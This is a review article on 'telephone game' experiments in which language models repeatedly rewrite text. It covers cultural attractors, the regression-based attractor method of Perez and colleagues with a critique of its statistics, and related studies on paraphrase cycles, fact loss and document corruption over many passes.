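# Cultural attractors in chains of language models: the telephone game studies

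## Transmission chains and the design of the 2024 experiment

In telephone game studies of language models, a model rewrites a text, a fresh copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on, while researchers measure how the text changes. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of writing. The studies are named after the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the final message with the original. Researchers call this sequence a transmission chain, in which each participant receives only the previous participant's output, and they call each step a generation.

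The central study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), comes from a group based mainly at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. It was motivated by the fact that language models increasingly work on text written by other language models, while most tests evaluate a single answer to a single human prompt. A bias too small to notice in one answer might add up over many. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had already run transmission chains with a language model in 2023, and earlier in 2024 part of the Inria group had released a framework for simulating whole populations of models that pass texts to one another. The study first appeared in July 2024 with the subtitle *Cumulative Changes and Attractors in Iterated Cultural Transmissions*. Perez, Kovac and colleagues (2025) presented a version at the machine learning conference ICLR with the subtitle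 *Cultural Attractors as Conceptual Tools to Evaluate LLMs in Multi-turn Settings*. "Multi-turn" here means after many generations, not in a conversation that a model remembers.

### Bartlett's chains

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett turned the game into a laboratory experiment at Cambridge in the 1910s and made it famous with his 1932 book *Remembering*. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the procedure, which Bartlett called serial reproduction. A participant read a story twice at normal speed and wrote it down from memory about 15 to 30 minutes later. The next participant read that version and did the same. Bartlett credited the idea to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who later founded cybernetics.

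His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale he picked because his English participants would find it hard to follow. In the tale, a wounded man falls down at sunrise and "something black" comes out of his mouth. In one chain this became a black thing that rushed out of his mouth, then a great black thing that flew out, and then "his soul fled black from his mouth". A few participants later his spirit left the world, and in the last version he just died. The strange image had become one that English readers already knew, and then it disappeared. Drawings changed in much the same way, and an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl ended up as a black cat.

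Bartlett called this conventionalization, the process by which unfamiliar material takes on the familiar forms of the group that receives it. He used almost no statistics, and instead printed whole chains and left readers to judge his interpretation. Later experimental psychologists criticised him for this, because a few selected chains cannot establish how general a tendency is.

### Cultural attraction theory

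The anthropologist Dan Sperber built a general theory on the idea that people transform what they pass on. In this literature, "culture" means any information that one individual gets from another, such as a recipe, a rumour or the spelling of a word. It does not refer to the values of particular nations (whose values language models express is the subject of separate research).

According to cultural attraction theory, people usually rebuild what they receive, using what they already know and like, rather than just copying it. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes. Most students would make the same correction, so different misspellings would all end up as the same spelling.

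In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) describes a defective photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than its original. If each copy is fed back in, the page eventually turns completely black, and from then on the machine produces perfect copies. Someone who saw only those later copies would conclude that the photocopier worked. Stability therefore doesn't prove faithful copying, because some contents are stable only once the defect can no longer alter them. Morin adds that distortions contribute to attraction only if they lean in a particular direction; random ones do not, however large they are. This matters for interpreting the later experiments, because it means that a large difference between the first and last texts of one chain is weak evidence of attraction. Better evidence requires many chains that start in different places and move toward the same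 one.

Such a place is called a cultural attractor. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, defines attractors as theoretical posits that capture how some variants of an idea are "more likely to be the outcome of transformations than others". Sperber meant the term as a statistical summary; an attractor, he wrote, "does not physically 'attract' anything". The underlying causes can lie in people's psychology or in their surroundings, such as whether there is clay for making tablets.

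Researchers have not agreed on how to express this definition mathematically. Buskell finds four notions in use. An attractor may be a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more frequent over time, or an equilibrium at which a population settles. These notions can identify different attractors in the same population. In a simulation of smoking habits by Claidière and Sperber, learners tend to shift toward five or twenty-five cigarettes a day, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke ten. If that preference is strong enough, the population gathers at ten, even though individual transformations do not tend toward it. Experimenters have also chosen different definitions. *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, a chain study with human participants, ran a clustering algorithm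 on the tenth generation and treated the four resulting clusters as attractors. A chain's starting point was strongly related to the cluster it ended in.

Perez and colleagues defined an attractor as an equilibrium, the value at which repeated rewriting would stop changing a text. This choice is less arbitrary in a simple chain than it would be in a real population. Each text in a chain has exactly one successor, so no one chooses among several versions, and there is no counterpart to the preference that pulled the simulated smokers to ten. Buskell himself thinks the four notions may well coincide when transformation is the only force.

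### How the chains work

A chain begins with an initial text by a human writer. The first model receives a fixed instruction followed by this text and produces a new text. A fresh copy of the same model then receives the same instruction followed by the new text, and the process runs for 50 generations. Perez and colleagues write the step as

textᵢ₊₁ = LLM(task, textᵢ)

where the task is the instruction and text₀ is the initial text. Nothing else goes in. After the first generation no model sees the initial text, and no model has any record of the versions before the one it received.

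This differs from Bartlett's procedure in two ways. His participants wrote from memory after a delay, so forgetting accounts for part of what they changed, whereas a model has the whole received text available while it writes. His participants were also different people with different interests. A chain in the main experiment is one model applied fifty times, which makes it much closer to Morin's photocopier than to Bartlett's chains of Cambridge students. The model's output still varies, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0.8. The same initial text can therefore lead to different final texts, so they ran every chain five times.

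They used three instructions, each of which also told the model to output the new text and nothing more:

- *Rephrase* asks for the text in other words, with its meaning unchanged.
- *Take inspiration* asks for a new, original text inspired by the one received.
- *Continue* asks the model to carry on from where the text stops.

*Continue* is the loosest of the three instructions. A model that follows it passes on only its continuation, so the model in generation two continues that text, and nothing requires it to keep any of the initial content.

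The 20 initial texts were 5 abstracts of computer science papers, 10 news articles and 5 social media comments. Perez and colleagues chose them to span the range of each property they planned to measure. For difficulty, they found the easiest and hardest abstracts in a large collection, marked five evenly spaced values from one to the other, and took an abstract close to each value. They did the same for toxicity with the social media comments, and for positivity and length with five news articles each. The spread is good, but it ties each property to one kind of text. For example, the five texts chosen to vary in toxicity are all social media comments, so the experiment could not show whether toxic comments and toxic news articles develop differently.

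The study used six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 from Meta, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. The 2024 version of the paper omits GPT-4o mini. In the main experiment, all were versions that their developers had further trained to follow instructions. All six are older and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results don't establish whether newer models drift to the same places.

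The experiment ran every combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts five times, which produced 1,800 chains with 90,000 generated texts in total. Each pairing of a model with an instruction has 100 chains, but these start from only 20 texts.

A linear chain like this is a simplification, and critics of chain experiments have long objected that people outside the laboratory learn from several others and more than once. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* replies that the simplicity of an experiment, like that of a model, is often valuable because leaving out other complexities lets the researcher see the effect of one variable. That seems right for a first study, and Perez and colleagues give the same reason for using only one model per chain. However, this makes the chains a poor guide to what happens when texts mix.

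### One message, three endings

One of the initial texts is an angry message from a social media discussion. The writer, apparently a Vietnam veteran, tells someone that they are no friend, lists their false accusations and sneers as proof, and calls them an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". Perez and colleagues print the version of this message that GPT-3.5 produced after 50 generations.

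Under *Rephrase*, the text becomes a short, civil note saying that the writer needs to end the friendship because the other person will not apologize for the accusation of dishonesty and the disrespectful comments about Vietnam. Most of the facts remain, but the insults have become a "lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The meaning has also changed, despite the instruction to preserve it, since the original denies that there was any friendship to end.

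*Take inspiration* led to a short sermon on the importance of authentic connection in busy lives, which called for a community of empathy and mutual respect but left out the quarrel and the war. *Continue* led furthest from the message, to a tribute to a dead friend whose laughter and light will be a "beacon of hope", which has almost nothing in common with the message except friendship.

These three chains, all from one text and one model, are illustrations, and they are no stronger as evidence than Bartlett's example of the black thing. Readers can check the selection on the companion site to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, which displays all 50 texts of any chain they choose.

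### The four measures

To go beyond illustrative examples, the researchers scored every text on four properties. Having people rate tens of thousands of texts would have been impractical, so all four scores are computed automatically, and each measures something narrower than its name suggests.

*Toxicity* is the output of Detoxify, a classifier trained on human-labelled online comments. It is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Perez and colleagues describe toxic content as dangerous or harmful, which is a much wider category. Bad medical advice in a courteous tone would presumably score close to zero, and politely worded contempt might too.

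Perez and colleagues measured *positivity* with VADER, which looks up a text's words in a list that rates how positive or negative each one is, then combines the ratings by rules into a score from −1 to 1. The score largely doesn't reflect the situation the words describe. The tribute to the dead friend is full of love, light, hope and gratitude, so it would very likely score as cheerful. They also call their four properties orthogonal, meaning independent of one another, but an insult would probably raise toxicity and lower positivity at once.

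*Difficulty* is the Gunning-Fog index, which roughly estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The usual formula is

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

where a complex word is one of three or more syllables, with some exceptions such as proper nouns. A text with 20 words per sentence and 10 percent complex words scores 12. The index takes no account of whether the text makes sense. Shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the score unchanged, and a hard idea in short words counts as easy.

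*Length* is the number of characters, regardless of content. This caused a problem under *Continue*, where Mistral 7B sometimes began to fill its texts with long strings of hashtags. The researchers removed these before the main analysis.

The four scores do not measure whether a text keeps the meaning of the initial text. To study meaning, Perez and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then compared the texts in pairs to see whether separate chains grew more alike.

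## How attractors are computed and what the experiment found

### One pass against many

Chains are worth running only if texts keep changing after the first rewriting, so Perez and colleagues compared each later generation with generation 1. For each model and instruction, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 100 values of a property at generation 1 with the 100 values at, say, generation 30. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of texts that score below a given value. If 60 percent of the texts score below some value in one set and 40 percent do in the other, the gap at that value is 20 percentage points. With 100 values in each set, a largest gap of about 20 points gives a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold of statistical significance.

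In most combinations of model, instruction and property, the p-values fell over the generations and ended near zero. This happened less often under *Rephrase* than under the two looser instructions. Toxicity scores quickly clustered tightly near 0. Positivity kept roughly its initial distribution under *Rephrase* but changed visibly under the other instructions. Texts became shorter on average in chains of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, but longer in chains of Mixtral. Under *Rephrase*, the embeddings, which represent meaning, stayed close to those of the initial texts.

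Perez and colleagues ran the test 49 times for each combination, once per later generation, and did not correct for the increased chance that at least one result would look significant by luck. They argue that a correction would be necessary only if they had counted a single low p-value among the 49 as a finding, whereas they publish all the p-values and draw their conclusion from the trend. That addresses the concern about one lucky result. But each generation is a rewrite of the one before, so a chance shift can persist, and a long run of low p-values is weaker evidence than the same number of independent results. The same pattern appeared across most of the models and properties, which is more convincing.

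To show why this matters in practice, Perez and colleagues compare the toxicity of two small models under *Take inspiration*. After one generation, Mistral 7B's texts look less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine generations Llama's are much less toxic. A developer who tested only single answers might therefore choose the wrong model. However, the comparison uses only one initial text, with five runs per model. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that toxicity in the chains from that text converges to values close to zero for all models and instructions. The two models therefore seem to differ mainly in how fast toxicity falls, and at generation nine it is still falling.

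### From a regression line to an attractor

A distribution can move without heading anywhere in particular. To estimate a destination, Perez and colleagues took the 100 chains for each model and instruction and fitted a straight line that predicts where a property ends from where it began:

final = I + s × initial

Here "initial" is the property's value in the human-written text, "final" is its value after 50 generations, I is the intercept and s is the slope. With a slope of 1, two initial texts that differ by 0.2 lead to final texts that still differ by 0.2 on average. With a slope of 0, the initial value doesn't help predict the final one.

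Now suppose that the final text becomes the initial text of another chain of 50 generations, and that the same line applies again. The attractor is the value that such a chain would return unchanged. If we call it l, then l = I + s × l, and therefore

l = I / (1 − s)

This is the attractor position. The attractor strength is 1 − s. After k chains, a text's expected value is

l + sᵏ × (initial − l)

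which means that each chain multiplies the remaining distance from the attractor by s. The distance shrinks toward zero whenever s lies between −1 and 1.

In an invented example for positivity, I = 0.35 and s = 0.3, so the attractor's position is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.7. A text that starts at −0.8 moves to 0.35 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.11 after one chain, 0.383 after two and 0.465 after three. A text that starts at 0.9 approaches 0.5 from above.

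Because k counts whole chains rather than generations, the strength depends on chain length. If every generation in the invented example moved texts the same proportion of the way toward the attractor, the slope for one generation would be about 0.98. A chain of 10 generations would then have a slope of 0.79 and a strength of 0.21, even with the same model and attractor position. Strengths from experiments with different chain lengths are therefore not comparable.

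Perez and colleagues checked the method by fitting the line to only the first 10 generations, computing the attractors from it, and plotting them over the distributions at generation 50. Judging by eye, they found that the distributions had shifted toward the predicted positions and that their spread seemed to reflect the predicted strengths, so they concluded that the method was suitable. The test is fairly easy to pass because it uses the same chains for the prediction and the outcome, and because some properties, especially toxicity, had largely settled by generation 10. A harder test would quantify the prediction error and compare it with the error of assuming that generation 50 will look like generation 10.

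One of the predicted attractors lay outside the range of values on the plot. This is likely when attraction is weak, because the formula divides by 1 − s, which is then so small that a slight error in the slope s changes the position a lot. With I = 0.05, raising the slope from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the position from 0.5 to 1. The position of a weak attractor is therefore much less certain than that of a strong one.

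### What made attraction stronger

Every combination of language model, instruction and property gave a slope between −1 and 1, so each had an attractor. To separate the three influences, Perez and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which an attractor's strength is the sum of one effect for the instruction, one for the language model and one for the property, plus random variation. The table gives the main differences, each with an interval that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right.

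| Comparison | Difference in strength, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| *Continue* over *Rephrase* | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| *Continue* over *Take inspiration* | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| *Take inspiration* over *Rephrase* | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity over length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity over positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity over difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |

These differences are sizeable on a scale where 0 means that the start is fully preserved and 1 means that it no longer matters. The differences between language models were less clear. Attraction was weaker in Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. Model size does not explain this well. Llama 3 70B had weaker attraction than Llama 3 8B, but Mixtral did not have weaker attraction than the smaller Mistral 7B.

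Texts settled at a higher positivity under *Take inspiration* and *Continue* than under *Rephrase*, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama 3 8B's texts settled at a significantly lower positivity than every other model's except the larger Llama's. The toxicity attractor was higher under *Continue* than under *Rephrase*, but only by 0.001 to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to matter in practice. The first version of the paper, which covered five models, listed several significant differences between models in the position of the toxicity attractor. In the appendix that covers all six models, the intervals for those differences all include zero.

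*Continue* and *Rephrase* differ in how much freedom they give the model, but also in what is passed on, since under *Continue* the model passes on none of the text it received. To isolate the effect of freedom, Perez and colleagues ran another experiment with Llama 3 8B, adding a request for "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes to the *Take inspiration* prompt. Freer instructions again produced stronger attractors for toxicity, positivity and difficulty, but not for length. Perez and colleagues suggest that a request for radical changes is mainly about a text's meaning and gives the model no more freedom over length than a request for minor changes. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiment is the best evidence in the paper that looser instructions themselves strengthen attraction, because only a few words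 differ between its conditions.

They also varied the temperature, again with Llama 3 8B. Higher temperatures, which make word choice more random, strengthened attraction under *Rephrase* and *Take inspiration* but not under *Continue*.

Perez and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with instruct models, which are the same models after further training to follow instructions. They ran both versions of Mixtral and of Llama 3 70B. The further training seemed to strengthen the attraction toward a particular level of toxicity, which fits the fact that developers train models to avoid toxic language. It also seemed to make the texts settle at a higher difficulty and a shorter length. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from only two pairs of models. The two versions also may not have been doing the same task, since a base model that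 receives an instruction may continue the text instead of following the instruction.

Estimates from 100 initial texts were close to those from the original 20. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each instruction on Llama 3 8B, and the original estimates fell within, or almost within, one standard deviation of the average over the rewordings. The main pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on one phrase such as "without modifying its meaning".

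### What the fitted numbers can bear

The method has several problems that follow from the formula and the numbers in the appendix. Perez and colleagues do not mention most of them, although some of their choices and checks at least partly address them.

It is not surprising that every condition had an attractor, because the formula yields one whenever the slope lies between −1 and 1. The slope falls in that range if the final texts preserve only part of the initial differences, as they would after almost any process that loses some information. Perez and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the strength of attraction on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than judging only whether an attractor exists. The informative results are therefore the differences in strength and position.

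Even so, the name "strength" is misleading. Strength measures how little a chain's final value depends on its initial one, not how tightly the final texts cluster. If a model ignored its input and returned a random text from a large library, the slope would be about 0 and the strength about 1, the score of an ideal attractor, even if the final texts were scattered over the whole scale. Clustering has to be judged from the distributions of the final texts. For toxicity, these distributions have a narrow peak, so the word "attractor" seems justified there. The temperature result is harder to interpret, because more randomness could weaken the influence of the initial text without drawing the final texts together.

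Perez and colleagues did not compare their chains with a deliberately random process, which would help to tell forgetting from convergence. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) made such a comparison in *Mutation Without Variation*, for chains in which a language model repeatedly altered a small computer program. They counted how many different programs each chain visited in 300 steps, rather than fitting a line. They ran the same count on a conventional procedure that replaces random parts of a program, which did not converge to a comparable degree.

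The method also can never find two attractors, because a straight line whose slope is below 1 has exactly one point at which input and output are equal. Yet the positivity of texts from both Llama 3 models developed two peaks. If half of a model's texts ended at 0.9 and half at −0.9, regardless of where they started, the fitted position would be 0, where there are no texts. The low positivity attractor of Llama 3 8B could therefore reflect a mixture of cheerful and gloomy endings rather than a preference for moderate ones. A stable average also doesn't mean that the texts have stopped changing. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rephrasing and translation led either to a small set of recurring outputs or to sentences that were still new when the experiment ended. A line fitted to the first and last values cannot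 distinguish these cases.

The 100 chains per condition also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they start from only 20 texts. Five runs from the same text show how much chance matters but add no new initial values. The problem is probably worse for toxicity, since scientific abstracts and news articles rarely contain insults, and the slope may then depend on a handful of social media comments. The repetition with 100 texts addresses the general concern well, but it is less clear how much it helps with toxicity, because that depends on how many of the added texts were toxic.

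The most serious statistical problem is that the data hardly narrowed the estimates of differences in position for the length and difficulty attractors. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before the data come in, and the data then narrow it. For the strength model, Perez and colleagues report a standard normal prior for each effect, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two such effects has a standard deviation of √2, so before any data its 95 percent interval runs from −2.77 to 2.77, a width of 5.54. In the appendix, the intervals for differences in the position of the length and difficulty attractors are almost the same width, between 5.2 and 5.6.

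The appendix does not state the priors for the position models, but the match strongly suggests that they were the same. Such priors suit positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, but not text length, which can easily be hundreds of characters. Taken literally, the interval for length would mean that *Rephrase* and *Continue* lead to attractors within about three characters of each other, which is hard to believe. The absence of significant differences in these positions is therefore very weak evidence about whether the models and instructions differ. The comparisons of strength do not have this problem, because their intervals are only 0.2 to 0.3 wide, so their precision comes from the data.

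### Evaluating models on many passes

Most tests score single answers, and so do the people whose ratings developers commonly use to train models. Perez and colleagues therefore propose that developers also evaluate and train models on what happens after many passes, with attractor strength and position as possible measures.

Properties often kept changing after generation 1 in the experiment, so a score from one pass is a poor guide to the state of a text after 50. The paper also claims that testing single passes would lead developers to choose the wrong model, but its only evidence for this is the example of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The interval for the difference between the two models' attractor positions for toxicity runs from −0.002 to 0.006, so there is no sign that Llama generally settles at a lower toxicity.

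*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides better evidence on rankings. This Microsoft Research study tested 19 models, including some of the strongest of spring 2026. The researchers gave each model a document, such as an accounting ledger, and asked it to make a change, such as splitting the ledger into separate files by type of expense. The model then had to reverse the change in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference is damage. The researchers repeated this with further pairs of edits, up to a total of 20 passes, and scored how much of the original survived.

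GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two passes, 91.5 and 91.1 percent, but 48.3 and 64.1 percent after 20. Laban and colleagues conclude that short tests are not enough to understand how models perform over long workflows. That is clearly right about the size of the damage, but the order of the models barely changed. The rank correlation between their scores after two passes and after 20 is about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The paper does not report this correlation, but it can be calculated from its table. A buyer could have learned from a short test roughly which models were better, but not how bad the damage would become or which of two closely matched models would degrade less.

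The correct result of these document chains is the original document, but there is no correct positivity for a text after 50 rewritings. To use attractors in evaluation, a developer would first have to decide which attractor positions are desirable and whether forgetting the initial text is a fault. It usually is under *Rephrase*, but under *Take inspiration* it may be what the user wanted. The proposal about training goes further beyond the data, because Perez and colleagues did not train any models. Their comparison of base and instruct models suggests that training can move attractors, but not that rating texts after many passes would produce better models than rating them after one.

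## What other telephone game experiments found

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether a language model that retells stories favours the same content as people do. They ran five preregistered experiments using material from earlier studies with human participants. Like people, ChatGPT-3 favoured content that was negative, social, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive.

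The preference for negative content and the later finding that texts drift toward higher positivity can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield looked at which parts of a story survived, while Perez and colleagues scored the words of the whole text. A model can keep the bad news in a story but report it in gentler words. The rise in positivity also came from the two instructions that ask for new text, not from *Rephrase*, which is closest to retelling a story.

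### Wording that goes in circles

In a later study of wording, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 generations. The chains tended to settle into a two-step cycle, in which each text closely resembled the one two generations earlier, rather than moving further from the original each time.

The wording can alternate between the same phrases while the content keeps changing. In one of their examples, a paragraph in praise of Australia, GPT-4o mini turned "an honest days pay" into "fair compensation", then "fair pay", and was still alternating between the two at generation 7. The landscapes were "stunning" in odd generations and "breathtaking" in even ones. Meanwhile, the claim that Australia is the best country in the world weakened to "one of the most remarkable places on Earth".

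To measure this, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They scaled it to run from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. Their periodicity score is

periodicity = 1 − average distance between textᵢ and textᵢ₋₂

A score of 0.67 means that texts two generations apart differ by 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differs by 0.68. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. On longer paragraphs, it ranged across tasks from 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style to 0.87 for translating back and forth between English and Chinese.

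The score alone can't establish a cycle, since a text that had stopped changing would score a perfect 1. Comparing every pair of texts in a chain gives better evidence. Texts from even generations resembled one another, as did texts from odd generations, but the two groups differed.

Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that has to change B can easily return to A. Consistent with this, the models grew more confident over the generations, both in producing each text from the one before and in reconstructing the earlier text from the later one. Another experiment supports this explanation more directly, because the chains went into a three-step cycle when the model was also given the text before the one it was paraphrasing and had to write something different from both.

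But their procedure probably made the cycles stronger. At each generation the model wrote ten candidates, and the researchers passed the most probable one to the next generation. When they passed a random candidate instead, the cycle was weaker.

Geng and colleagues tested the role of chance by running chains of 50 generations with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely next word, and with sampling, where it chooses at random, weighted toward more likely words. The initial texts were 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news articles.

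With greedy decoding, the chains soon began to repeat themselves. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". With sampling, Qwen still alternated between its two sentences, but Llama kept adding material. By generation 50, its five-word sentence had grown to 36 words about background information, the setting and a "solid foundation" for later events.

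Sampling might only have delayed the repetition, so Geng and colleagues extended the chains of GPT-4o mini to 500 generations. In the last 50, only 5 to 11 percent of the chains, depending on the collection, produced three or fewer different sentences, and 66 to 76 percent still produced at least one sentence that had never appeared before. But the average chain contained only about 100 to 160 different sentences over the 500 generations, so most of its outputs were repeats.

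These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who also used sampling but found persistent cycles. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by even one character, whereas near repetition also raises the periodicity score. A chain can therefore keep producing new sentences while staying close to two earlier ones.

The straight-line method of Perez and colleagues cannot represent such a cycle or two separate attractors. Each application of the line multiplies a text's distance from the attractor by the slope s, so a text can alternate between sides of the attractor only if s is negative. If s is between −1 and 0, the swings die out, and if s is below −1, they grow. At exactly −1 they continue forever, but their size depends on where the text started, so the line does not draw texts from many starting points into the same cycle.

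This probably does little harm to the main results of Perez and colleagues, because such changes in wording barely affect their four measures. For example, swapping "begin" and "start" leaves the number of letters unchanged.

### Mixing models and prompts

Real texts often pass through several models, which might break up these patterns. Wang and colleagues alternated among four models and, separately, chose one of four prompts at random in each generation. The two-step cycle persisted in both cases, though varying the prompts was a mild test because they were near synonyms, such as "paraphrase" and "rephrase". Requiring varied vocabulary and sentence structure in the prompt lowered the periodicity score from 0.80 to 0.67, and swapping some words after each generation lowered it from 0.77 to 0.62.

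Geng and colleagues found that alternating prompts increased the number of distinct sentences, but some sentences still recurred. Sentences also recurred when GPT-4o mini alternated with DeepSeek V4 Flash, from another company, which suggests that different models share many of the same preferences in wording. Perez and colleagues also ran some chains of different models but left populations with diverse instructions to future work.

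### What happens to the content

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked facts, certainty, viewpoints, arguments and emotions through chains of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains per condition, each with 100 generations. They prompted the model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After the last generation, they used a different prompt to have it share the result with a human reader.

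The factual text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 facts survived as the article shrank from 195 words to about 50. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 generations. The city's name always survived, but only about a third of the dates did. Quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within one to three generations.

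Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this as compression without substitution, meaning that the model deletes information but does not replace it. Their own examples contradict this. In the original article, a councilman who opposes the library project mentions that a parks project in 2019 exceeded its budget by 40 percent. In one final version, the councilman is gone and the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%".

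A short post about a new job in Seattle changed even more. The original gave March 15 as the writer's last day at the old job, but the final version made it the start date of the new one. The final version also added that the writer was looking for housing in named neighbourhoods and had to live near the light rail line.

The test of certainty used ten specially written texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores fell from 4.81 points to 0.60, and all ten texts ended near 4.4. This is some of the best evidence of a cultural attractor in these studies, because hedged texts became more assertive while assertive ones became less so, until their scores nearly matched. The evidence also doesn't depend on a fitted line.

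Their claims did not converge in the same way, at least in the two final texts printed in the paper. The text that started out hedged says that sweeteners may not help much with weight loss, because people eat more later in the day. The one that started out assertive says that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. Both sound moderately confident, but they would give readers different impressions of sweeteners.

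The test of viewpoints used one text about how organizations should handle personal data, which described three perspectives. On average, 0.91 of the three survived, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100 to 59 percent. The researchers counted a perspective as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so a change of vocabulary alone could make one count as lost. The final version that they showed to readers still includes the benefits, the risks and the question of trust, but as a numbered list of trade-offs. It omits the original's "some observers suggest" and no longer shows that people disagree.

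The model kept more of the arguments that people tend to find persuasive. When four arguments about a policy appeared in one text, it kept 25 percent of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14 percent from the weak ones. It kept arguments for and against the policy about equally well. The gap between strong and weak arguments was small or absent when each argument had its own chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that weak arguments lose more than strong ones when they share a text with others, but this difference in loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

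The results for emotion help to explain the apparent conflict between the earlier studies. In posts about changing jobs, anxiety remained the main emotion in 96 percent of texts after 100 generations, anger in 94 percent and joy in 89 percent, but disgust in only 4 percent. When the model then had to write for a human reader, anxiety fell to 27 percent and anger to 59 percent, mostly turning into hope. This fits the idea that models can preserve negative content when they relay it but make it more positive when they write something new for people.

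Another language model, GPT-oss-20b, assigned the emotion labels. It had to choose one of five emotions and could not label a text neutral, so a text could keep its label while losing most of its feeling. The most excited post, which opened with "I'M SHAKING", became a report that "the user is relocating to Seattle" and feels both excitement and anxiety. The emotional intensity of such posts fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 7.

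### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each of the five topics. Some read the original texts, and others read versions that had gone through the chain and the final rewrite for humans.

People who read the original library article answered 81 percent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for those who read the final version. The final version omitted the answers to two of the questions, and almost none of its readers got those right. They scored 78 and 88 percent on the other two. The lower overall score therefore reflects information missing from the text, and there is no sign that people remembered the remaining information less well.

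According to the paper's summary, people found the transmitted content more credible. This finding comes only from the sweetener texts, whose credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Both originals were deliberately extreme. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called their benefits "an irrefutable fact". Almost any sensible editing would probably have made them more credible, so it is unclear whether ordinary writing would also gain credibility.

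On other topics, readers noticed problems with the texts. Ratings of how fairly a text about a controversial campus speaker presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Readers also found the most excited job post less genuine, with ratings falling from 6.02 to 4.74. People who read the final library article were less likely to feel they had enough information. However, support for the library project and for hosting the speaker did not differ significantly between the groups.

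The experiments with readers are valuable because most chain studies use only automatic scores. But readers saw only one final version of each original, not a sample from the 100 chains, so some results may reflect the peculiarities of that version. The chains used one model and few source texts, including only one news article and one text about data, so other articles might not lose the same things.

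The instruction is a bigger problem for the claim that transmission itself destroys information. A model asked for "the important parts" should leave things out, and here it was asked 100 times, so it lost two-thirds of the facts partly because it followed instructions. The invented details and the misplaced 40 percent are different, because the prompt didn't ask for them.

### What reduces the loss

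*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another, suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. Models passed each brief on for six generations, with an instruction to reproduce everything. Each brief contained 12 invented facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions. Zeng used five message formats, including free prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact exactly, and JSON, which stores data in labelled fields.

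The stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, preserved at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format. A much smaller one, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, preserved between 61 and 82 percent. It did best when writing prose with an instruction to be exact. In a stricter count of facts that survived word for word, this instruction raised its score from 71 percent with free prose to 82 percent.

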